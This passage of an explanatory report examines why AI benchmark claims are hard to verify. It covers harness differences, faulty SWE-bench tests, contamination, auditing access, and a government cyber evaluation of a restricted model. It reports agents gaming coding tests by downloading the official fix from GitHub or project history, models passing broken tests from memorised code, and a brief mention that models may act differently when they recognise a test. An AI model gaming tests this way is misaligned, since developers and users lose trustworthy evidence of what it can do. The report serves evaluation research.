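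The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, although here one outside organisation ran both tests. ARC Prize, the non-profit that maintains the puzzles, tested a preview of o3 on 100 hidden tasks. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives a score of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation. At later list prices, it would have cost $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the smaller run and about $5 to pay a person to solve the puzzle.

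Four months later, ARC Prize tested the version of o3 available to customers. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier. The score on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from about 30%, if the model failed every missing task, to about 93%, if it solved them all.

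OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less compute available and tuned for chat. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but it didn't train the released model directly on them. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of the preview without that training, so it's unclear how much the training helped. Although independent testers had confirmed the December scores, those scores were a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

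### When the harness differs

OpenAI reported that o1, an earlier reasoning model, solved 48.9% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron got only 30%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so this gap is also far too large to be due to chance. Here, the known difference between the two tests is the harness.

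OpenAI used a harness called Agentless, which gives the model very specific instructions for solving each problem. Cuadron used OpenHands, in which the model decides which files to read, what to change and when to run the tests. The amount of reasoning also mattered, but less. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1 scored 29.1% in OpenHands at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort.

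Cuadron suspected that Agentless favours models that have memorised solutions. The different scores don't establish this, since a model could also do better in Agentless because it has fewer decisions to make. Cuadron and colleagues found evidence of a different weakness in 4,018 runs by various models. Reasoning models often planned at length when they should have tried something. Some issued a series of commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and others gave up because they had predicted failure. Models solved fewer problems in runs with more of this behaviour.

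So o1 was probably bad at working freely in OpenHands. That matters to a customer who wants an agent to work without detailed instructions, but a company whose software guides the model through each step might well get close to OpenAI's score. In OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than half of the problems, although The Decoder notes that this model may have had an advantage because it helped develop the test procedure.

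### Rebuilding an undocumented harness

OpenAI's gpt-oss models should have been easier to check, because anyone can download and run the exact models OpenAI tested. OpenAI reported that the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 26% on the benchmark's official leaderboard.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the test only briefly. The model had one attempt at each problem and a terminal tool "similar to the Codex CLI", OpenAI's coding program. Outsiders had neither the harness nor a list of the tools. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, worked out what was missing by studying the model's behaviour.

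The first clue came from the logs of the leaderboard run, where the model had tried 860 times to use a tool called "apply_patch" that didn't exist in that harness. Codex has a tool of that name, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to rely on it in training rather than made it up. When Mavrin added the tool, these failures disappeared.

To find other missing tools, Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b 651 prompts without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to use. Asking the model for a list didn't work well, because it named more than 170 tools, most of them in under 2% of its answers. It mentioned a tool for deleting files in about 9% of answers but never tried to use it. Comparing the tools the model mentioned with those it called left a tool for running commands and four file tools, which listed folders, searched files, opened files and applied patches.

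The model didn't use the tools reliably when Mavrin defined them in the developer's message, where OpenAI's documentation says to put them. When Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message, the model used the folder tool on 99% of the prompts that called for it, compared with 29% without any definitions. The last problem was that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on its own message format, Harmony, but most software converts messages to a more common format, which may distort them. Mavrin therefore wrote a harness that uses Harmony directly.

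With these changes, gpt-oss-20b almost exactly matched its published scores:

| Test | Published (%) | Mavrin (%) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

Mavrin knew the target scores in advance and could have adjusted the harness until one of them matched, but getting three matches that way would be much harder. In the high-effort runs, the model often ran out of working memory, and Mavrin restarted the affected runs until they finished. If OpenAI counted such runs as failures, the agreement on the high-effort score is partly accidental. The medium-effort scores don't have this problem, and the one on SWE-bench Verified agrees with the published score to within 0.1 points.

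Mavrin also blames the harness for the 36-point gap on gpt-oss-120b. That is plausible, since the 860 failed calls came from the larger model, but Mavrin reproduced only the smaller model's scores. An outsider's low score can't refute a published score unless the outsider's harness suits the model about as well as the developer's did. Users face the same difficulty, because a published score only shows how the model performed in the developer's harness.

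### How many claims could outsiders check?

Few people would go to as much trouble as Mavrin, and nobody could do the same for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often the published information is enough to verify a claim. Chaudhury used a six-part checklist to judge 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

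Chaudhury found three main obstacles. Some claims were worded so ambiguously that it was unclear what would confirm them. For others, the developer had left out part of the test procedure, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For still others, outsiders couldn't get the materials they needed. The audit is a small proof of concept, and a claim that nobody can check may still be true. The gpt-oss scores, for example, were accurate, though they would probably have failed such an audit.

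In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in model documentation and benchmark reports. Mahule rated 38.1% as well supported and 20.1% as unsupported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can have good evidence that outsiders can't reproduce.

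Academic results, like those from companies, can be hard to check. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat studies of language models from two leading 2024 conferences. They began with 85 articles. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. When the team tried to run the code, 13 of the 18 turned out to be unusable.

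That left five studies. The team ran each one several times, calculated a 95% range for the results and checked whether the original numbers fell inside it. It couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. With only five failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% by the rule for repeated failures. The more telling result is that only five of 69 studies, or 7%, got as far as a test. The original results may also have been correct at the time, because companies update commercial models and outsiders can't see what has changed.

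Developers' tables comparing their model with its rivals can also mix scores obtained under different conditions. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, the developers had copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports, so the scores may come from different harnesses and settings. The developers had run the rival models themselves under a single set-up in only eight reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Türkoğlu had AI models read the reports and used a script to confirm their quotations, but no person has checked how the models classified the reports.

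### Checking a model that few people can use

Checking is hardest when a developer restricts access to the model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The sceptic also said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

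The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model in a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

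Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do this, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, since nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews all the public evidence it could find two months after the model's announcement. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting a known flaw as separate abilities. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

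Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good. According to Epoch, they were right about an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. AISI originally reported that the model couldn't complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but Epoch cites a later AISI result in which the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a difference between the two models.

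Epoch didn't run these tests itself. Its index combines scores from AISI, from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, and from a security company called XBOW, though Epoch couldn't confirm how XBOW produced its scores. Most of the benchmarks count a single attempt, while Anthropic's test on financial contracts gives the model eight. These differences make the exact size of the lead uncertain. But several separate tests, including AISI's, show results in the same direction, which is good evidence that the improvement in exploits was real.

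The evidence about finding flaws is weaker because it lacks a baseline. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase might reflect Mythos Preview's ability, or it might be because companies suddenly searched much harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

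Two reports support that second explanation. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already searched, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its advantage may mostly be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

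### Who does the checking, and on what terms

The outside testers in these cases differ in how they get access, who pays them and what they may publish:

| Tester | Access | Funding | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, an independent institute | Mostly models that are already public | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Free to publish FrontierMath scores for any model |
| METR, an independent institute | Usually by agreement with the developer | No payment for evaluations, but free access and tokens from developers | Publishes its own reports |
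| ARC Prize, a leaderboard with hidden questions | Public models, and o3 before release at OpenAI's invitation | Non-profit; OpenAI gave credits for testing the released o3 | Publishes scores, and the answers to public tasks |
| AISI, a government institute | Includes restricted models such as Mythos Preview | Public money | Publishes averages and charts |

FrontierMath shows how funding can complicate a tester's position. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch has since admitted it should have been more open with them.

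Critics worried that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the solutions. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Glazer of Epoch, who believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before completing its own evaluation. Epoch's later result gives some reassurance, because a model that had memorised the solutions would presumably have solved more than 10% of the problems. However, the released o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had tested in December.

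Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do worse on these 50. This comparison can only reveal serious cheating, because for a model that scores around 25%, the scores on the two groups would have to differ by about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. The set was still unfinished when OpenAI announced the o3 score. Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

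Hidden questions protect better against this problem, and ARC Prize's leaderboard still uses them for its newest puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models score below 1% on the hidden set. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so they are no longer fully secret. The tester also may not be free to choose the settings. For example, ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two levels of computation "at OpenAI's direction".

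A tester that takes no money from a developer still isn't fully independent if it needs the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three, done without any company involvement, were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. A government institute such as AISI has public funding and access to restricted models, but other researchers still can't repeat its tests, and Epoch had to read some of AISI's scores off published charts.

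Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outside assessments that use confidential information usually rest on individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can strongly influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A favourable report is therefore less convincing if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

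*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as developers' usual reasons for limiting access. Misuse of Mythos Preview was a plausible danger, given what AISI found. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the information should stay confidential, but point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under strict conditions. Confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving out basic facts about a test. OpenAI could have named the tools that gpt-oss used, or put o3's computing budget next to its score, without giving anyone access to a dangerous model.

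Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, and four levels of assurance to indicate how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and don't consider the top two feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Some members of the group work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from the plan. The group also wants auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and depend less on payments from the companies they assess.

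## Does a high score show an ability or a fault in the test?

Even if an auditor with full access to a model confirms its score exactly, the score can mislead. The grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which was long a standard benchmark in announcements of new models. They then affected the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as its replacement.

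### Correct fixes that fail

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request that an open-source project has already resolved. For each task, the benchmark includes the code from before the change, the report, the programmers' change (the "gold patch") and the tests that came with it. The model gets only the old code and the report, and its patch must pass the tests.

Real projects supply thousands of realistic tasks this way, but programmers write the tests to check their own changes, so a different correct change may fail them. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5 to 10% of the 500 were still faulty. They had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, and judged 14 of those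 40 invalid.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were to blame, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on details of one particular solution. A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for support for type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
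- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they covered features the task didn't mention. One change to sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three separate problems. The task describes one of them, and the tests check all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is broken. Faulty tasks are overrepresented in any such selection, since even a perfect programmer would fail them. The same happens with images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that image classifiers tend to get wrong. In the half of the set that comes from ImageNet, 51% of the best model's errors were on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

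The 16% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark either, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 passed those consistently, their tests don't reject every reasonable fix, but some may accept bad ones. If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%, which left only about three points for improvement.

Such faults are common in other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety tests. Experts checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%, so the true share may be lower, unless the agent also missed many faults. The agent had independently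 flagged both the pylint and the sympy task. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average score rose by 9.9%.

### Fixes that the model remembers

The SWE-bench projects are public and popular, and developers train their models on such code. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the tasks in the Verified set. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the gold patch and the tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much the answers contained that GPT-5 hadn't already revealed.

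All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, wrote out a new rule for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Such exact recall proves that the text was in the training data, because a model wouldn't guess a comment word for word. It doesn't prove that the memory helped the model solve the task, or show how much it raised the score. The text could have come from Django's current code, which includes the fixes, rather than from the benchmark. A failure to recall a task doesn't show that the task was absent from the training data, because GPT-5 may not have found the right prompt.

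Vaguer forms of recall need a comparison with material from outside the benchmark, because a model can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on files from outside it.

The most worrying sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the task doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a setting of this name might have arrived in about version 4.1 of Django, which is correct, and it used this memory to pass. A model without inside knowledge should have failed these faulty tests, so passing them is a sign of contamination. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points of the total score, more than the whole field had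 gained in six months.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much models' scores depend on familiarity with the code by disguising it. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some passages without changing what the program does. Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the reports barely lowered them.

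Disguising the code might also make it harder for anyone to understand, since "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This is the right control, but it is weak because the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily offset. Familiarity probably explains some of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

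### The replacement test

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages and gives more detailed instructions. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there in its tests, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents investigated each one. A researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of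 the full benchmark, though the engineers never looked at the 445 tasks that passed the filter. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name a replacement.

Some tests had the familiar fault of requiring unstated details. Some instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

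If we leave out those lenient tests, about 23 to 25% of the tasks had tests that could reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75 to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the fix or copying it.

Some models certainly copied solutions. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that agents could find the official fix in the project's stored history of changes or download it from GitHub, where the projects keep their code. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub before running its own tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, a few weeks before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the history.

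In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. The other 114 are worth about 16 points on a 731-task benchmark, so copying had inflated the score a lot. The paper also cites a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 give an idea of how many results change by chance.

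The two benchmarks between them had faults that push scores in opposite directions:

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests insist on unstated details | The function has to be called "get_annotation" | Lowers |
| Tests cover other features | The task describes one of three problems | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | One space or two | Lowers |
| The grading software breaks | The grader can't install its tests because the agent correctly edited the same file | Lowers |
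| Tests check too little | A storage feature that never stores anything passes | Raises |
| Instructions give the fix away | The task names the block of code to change | Raises |
| The agent copies the fix | It downloads the official patch | Raises |
| The model remembers the fix | It knows about "edit_only" from training | Raises |

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but that number overstates the gap with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of these tasks they changed only grading files, for instance so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. Of the rest, about 180 had faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that make a task too easy. Faulty tasks therefore mostly lowered scores, while copying and memory raised them, so nobody could tell from a published score alone whether it was too high or too low.

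In the repaired version, agents have no internet access beyond the connection to their own model, and the grader applies each patch to a clean copy of the project. On one task that no system had solved before, all five systems succeeded once the instructions said to remove the ending ".app" from a name. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so most of the earlier rise was probably not due to copying. Memorization is harder to rule out because the fixes are older than the models. A pass still means only that the tests succeeded, and maintainers reject many fixes that pass the tests.

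### Keeping the answers out of training

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new word problems in the style of GSM8K. A model that has learned this kind of arithmetic should do equally well on both sets. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggested they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about as well on both. The design is still useful, though today's models are far beyond this level of arithmetic.

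The new problems have to be exactly as hard as the old ones, or a difference in difficulty will look like contamination. They also take a lot of work to write, and once published they can end up in training data too.

Testers can instead use questions that are newer than the model. SWE-rebench, which supplied the 110 newer tasks for the disguise experiment, keeps collecting new bug reports for this purpose. But newer questions may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so contamination may not explain the whole gap of about 30 points.

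*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls a date split "evidence, not proof", because outsiders have to take the developer's word for when the training data ends, and developers often continue training afterwards. An agent with internet access can also look up a question published the same day.

A hidden test avoids some of this. Artificial Analysis first replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are written from scratch, and their solutions are never added to the real projects. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists a set of 132 unreleased tasks in place of DeepSWE. These tasks involve changes to real open-source projects, so their solutions may already be published, and the agents have internet access. Any attempt that looks up the original solution therefore scores zero.

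Outsiders can't check a secret test for faults. Anyone could read the pylint test and see that it was unfair, because it was public. If it had been secret, only its owner could have found out why a correct solution failed.

Another precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the makers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. This works only if developers do the filtering, and it misses copies that leave the string out, such as a blog post that discusses the answers. If a model can recite the string, it was probably trained on the files. Agents can also use the string to find solutions online, and Artificial Analysis counts it as cheating if an agent gets a solution by searching the web for a task's canary string.

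None of these methods shows that a test is free of contamination, but they fail in different ways, so a model that does equally well on old tasks, new tasks of matched difficulty and hidden tasks probably isn't relying on memory. The same checks matter for claims about training methods, because contamination can make a useless method look effective.

### Do faulty tests still rank models correctly?

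Defenders of benchmarks can accept all these faults and still argue that a benchmark is useful if the better model usually gets the higher score, since scores were never supposed to be exact measurements. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes a strong case for this view from the history of image recognition. Models' scores changed even between similar sets of images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. This was true even on ImageNot, a set that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

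Corrections to faulty tests sometimes support this. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* scored models strictly against corrected labels on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the new ranking correlated at 0.93 with the old one, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 also left the ranking almost unchanged.

But errors in a test can change how systems rank. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. Experts found errors in 52.8% of one widely used part of it. The team then corrected a random sample of 100 questions and retested 16 agents on it. Some agents moved by as many as nine places, and CHESS went from seventh to first as its score rose from 62% to 81%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32.

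The sample of 100 questions was large enough to rank the agents sensibly, because the ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534 questions. Luck would still reorder agents of similar quality. With only 16 agents, the true value of the 0.32 correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Even a correlation of 0.7 would mean that the errors had distorted the ranking considerably.

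A test's faults seem to change the ranking of models only when they affect some models more than others. A task that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount. Copying and memorization can raise some scores more than others, because one agent may look for the official fix when another doesn't, and developers train on different data. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Someone choosing between the two by rank would have chosen differently a week later. Copying may not fully explain the change, because the new test also had different tasks.

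The ranking near the top of a leaderboard may be unreliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that 13 models share the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified, and that either of the top two could plausibly belong anywhere from first to sixth place. A ranking also can't support a claim about a level of ability, such as that an agent fixes 80% of bugs. OpenAI uses coding scores when it decides whether a model is safe to release, and that decision depends little on which model ranks first.

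Hardt agrees that language models have weakened the case for rankings, since a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same extra training on the benchmark's subject before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared. This allows a fairer comparison of what the models could learn to do. However, developers of closed models may not allow this training, and a customer who uses a model as it comes may care more about how it performs without it.

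## What experiment can show that a system has an ability, or lacks it?

Even on a benchmark with no faulty tasks and no leaked answers, a success is more informative than a failure. One confirmed repair shows that an agent can repair that bug, but an agent that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or a higher limit on the length of its answer.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with chains of exceptions, withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4. Early versions reported that the model got only 7 of 11 questions right at low reasoning effort, and suggested that models of this family need more computation for such rules. The researchers later found that none of their saved programs could have produced that result. When they reran the 11 questions and checked that every answer was complete, the model got all 11 right. They think a fault in their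 harness most likely caused the low score. Chance could also explain it, since if four errors fell at random across two runs of 11 questions, all four would land in the same run about 9% of the time.

### What a claim of inability needs

Anyone who claims that a system lacks an ability has to rule out other reasons for failure. The tasks must have solutions, and the answers must fit within the model's output limit. The tester should try several prompts and allow several attempts at each. A claim about language models in general needs several models, preferably from different developers, since one model's weakness may come from its own training. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

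Whether the model should have tools depends on the claim. Banning calculators makes sense in a test of mental arithmetic, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model performs with a calculator, which is how most customers would use it.

Comparing a system with people matters most when someone concludes from its failure that it doesn't really reason. People copy numbers wrongly and lose their place in long calculations, but nobody takes this as proof that they can't reason. For a fair comparison, the people need the same instructions, time and aids as the system.

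### Towers and river crossings

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. The general press soon covered their claim that the models lacked an ability. Puzzles have two advantages over published mathematics problems. Researchers can make them harder in small steps, and a program can check every move.

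The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes stands on the first of three pegs, and the player has to move it to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

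In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their success rates fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models began to write shorter trains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given the algorithm, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Some commentators went further, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results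 as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that long solutions may not fit into the model's answer. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, which gives the third column of the table below. The last two columns show the chance of completing the puzzle without an error if the model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

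| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No error at 99% per move | No error at 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is too small for the 13-disk solution but leaves ample room for the eight-disk one. The first version of Lawsen's reply put the largest puzzle that would fit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, because Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list again after every move. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the token limit does not explain the collapse at eight.

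Lawsen then argued that the models stop by choice. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. In the Apple experiment, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

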